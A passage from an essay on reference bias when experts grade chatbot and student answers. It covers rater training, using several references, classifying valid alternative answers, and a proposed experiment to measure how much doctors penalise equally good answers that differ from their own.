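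New criteria could also be too narrow. The instructions require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers, so a harmless difference between them could become a requirement. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped a similar step from Rubricon for that reason. Applying the second test from *Rubrics on Trial* to each new criterion might catch such mistakes, and applying it to the original criteria would remove narrow ones.

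### Whether to answer before reading

A fluent but wrong answer can still persuade an expert who applies better criteria. One safeguard is for experts to work out their own answer before they read the chatbot's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. Another group saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations matched an expert panel's choice, and half contained a deliberate but plausible error.

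| | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: chose the experts' answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Good advice: chose the experts' answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected substantially against bad advice. When the advice was good, judging first did no statistically significant harm, but the study was too small to rule harm out. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

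The same step could make reference bias worse, because experts may become attached to an answer they have just worked out. Yan discusses whether an early judgement creates a commitment, but did not measure it. The trainees could still change their minds. Good advice turned a wrong first answer into a right one in 19.5% of all cases, or at least 36% of the cases where the first answer was wrong.

Yet a cardiologist who marks down lisinopril is undervaluing an answer as good as her own, which differs from a trainee mistakenly rejecting good advice. The experiment mostly avoided cases with equally good answers, because the researcher prioritized revising any scenario where the panel saw an equally defensible alternative. None of the rating studies described so far compares scores from experts who wrote an answer first with scores from experts who didn't, so the size of any attachment added by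 writing one is unknown.

A possible compromise is for the expert to write down beforehand what a good answer must achieve, but not how. The treasurer would note that the company needs protection against a fall in the euro and must know what happens if the customer pays late. She could then judge a fluent answer against these requirements without having a preferred transaction to defend. It is not clear whether this would keep the protection that Yan found.

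### Training raters and giving them several references

Medical schools have long tried to train assessors not to use themselves as the standard. In frame-of-reference training, assessors watch sample performances, score them and discuss the scores until they apply the same standards. According to the guidelines in *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a meta-analysis from outside medicine found that this training moderately improves accuracy. One eight-hour course, in which doctors practised with actors playing patients and trainees, still had modest benefits eight months later, but a half-day workshop did not make assessors agree more. The guidelines conclude that training can reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

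An eight-hour course for 300 experts at $100 an hour, the numbers The Information reported for OpenAI, would cost $240,000 in fees alone. A bigger worry is that if every top-scoring sample recommends amlodipine, the doctors will learn to agree with one another and to mark down lisinopril, much as examiners can learn a principal examiner's bias from seeded answers. A better course would include two top-scoring samples that recommend different drugs, and would ask anyone who scored them differently to explain what was wrong with the one they marked lower. The anchors in the history trial could do the same if they included two top-scoring answers with opposite conclusions.

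Written references need the same variety. Freitag and colleagues found that a second ordinary translation hardly improved automatic scoring, whereas deliberate paraphrases did. Professional answers have a similar sampling problem. If one expert in ten would use a particular valid method, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent references uses it is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

That is 27% for three references and 65% for ten, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. A typical GDPval task took a professional seven hours, so 22 references would take 154 hours. It would take far less time to show a second expert the first reference, ask for the best answer that takes a different approach, and have a third expert check that the new answer is just as good. The grader would then compare each output with the reference it most resembles.

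Adding references does not help if the final standard is still a majority view. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written law exams, describes a Thai study in which three examiners read the same answers differently on a point that the grading rules left open. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. Nagl suggests that researchers testing an automatic grader should accept any defensible grade.

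### Classifying differences before taking off marks

German exam law does more than most rubrics to protect valid alternatives. An examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons, but can still give it fewer points if the argument is weak. Nagl applies the same idea to studies that compare machine-written rubrics with an expert's, saying that researchers should treat the expert's rubric as one reference and classify each departure from it before counting it as an error.

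The same step could apply to the answers themselves. The table adapts the distinctions that Nagl draws for law exams to the currency question.

| How the answer differs | Example | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alternative | Uses a loan instead of a forward contract | Gives equal marks for equal work |
| Result of an earlier mistake | Misreads an interest rate, then calculates correctly from it | Takes off marks once |
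| New mistake | Buys euros when the company needs to sell them | Takes off marks |
| Method nobody foresaw | Recommends a put option | Sends it to an expert |

A grader who recognises a valid alternative may not know how many marks to give it. Suppose a law question gives four points for deciding whether a contract exists and six for working out the damages. A candidate who argues defensibly that there is no contract never reaches the damages. Marking the answer out of ten limits it to four points, while marking it out of four gives full marks for less work. Nagl uses an example with the same point values to show that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases in advance. Nagl also recommends that examiners write separate marking paths for the alternatives they can foresee.

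The main drawback is the time it takes experts. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of items before the combined grading was as accurate as human grading. The classification may also bring back the bias it was meant to catch, because the treasurer who wrote the rubric may honestly believe that a loan is a poor choice. A second treasurer who would have used a loan should therefore review any answer that the first marks down for its method.

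Nagl proposes testing a grader before use by giving it a good answer and a version that takes a different but defensible approach, then checking whether the second scores as well as the first. The review, which searched up to October 2026, found no automatic grader of legal answers that researchers had tested this way.

### A direct test

A similar check on human experts could measure reference bias. Suppose researchers recruit 60 doctors and choose 40 treatment questions, each with two standard options that trials have found about equally effective. Several weeks before scoring, each doctor says which option they would choose for each question. The researchers keep the questions on which the doctors are fairly evenly divided. Other experts then write an answer for each option, matched for length, layout and detail, because the lawyers' comparisons showed how much length can matter.

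A separate panel of 20 doctors, which should be evenly split between those who favour each option so that their habits roughly cancel out, checks the pairs. The researchers drop any pair in which the panel clearly prefers one answer. This keeps the questions with equally defensible answers and removes the rest, which is the reverse of what the trainee-teacher study did. A panel of 20 can't prove that a particular pair is equal, since a 10–10 split is compatible with a true preference of 70% for one answer. A remaining difference in quality matters less than it might seem, because it affects the scores from doctors of both habits.

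Each of the 60 doctors scores one answer to every question from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assign each doctor an answer that recommends either the option the doctor would have chosen ($D = 0$) or the other option ($D = 1$). They then fit the scoring model with a separate severity for each doctor and a separate quality for each answer. In this model, $\lambda$ is the average number of points a doctor takes off an equally good answer for recommending the other option.

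The test would not have to be enormous. If doctors' scores are about as noisy as those in Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment, with an unexplained standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the penalty itself varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of $\lambda$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.7^2 \times \frac{2}{20} + 0.5^2}{60}} \approx 0.095$$

Each doctor would score 20 matching and 20 non-matching answers. The 95% margin of error is about 0.19 points, so the study would have a good chance of detecting a 0.3-point penalty. At ten minutes an answer, the scoring would take 400 hours.

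Two additions would make the result more useful. For a random half of the questions, doctors could write out their own answer just before scoring. If $\lambda$ is higher for those questions, writing an answer increases attachment to it. With the same 60 doctors, though, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 points or more. Researchers could also plant the same small error, such as a wrong dose, in both answers to a few extra questions. If doctors find it more often in the answer they wouldn't have given, they are scrutinising that answer more closely, as Mahoney's reviewers did.

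The same design could test the remedies on new questions. Some doctors could score after frame-of-reference training, others with a repaired rubric, and others with two references that recommend different options. These trials would need the planted errors, because a doctor who gives every answer an 8 has a $\lambda$ of zero but would be useless as a grader. A remedy should lower $\lambda$ without making doctors miss more of the errors.
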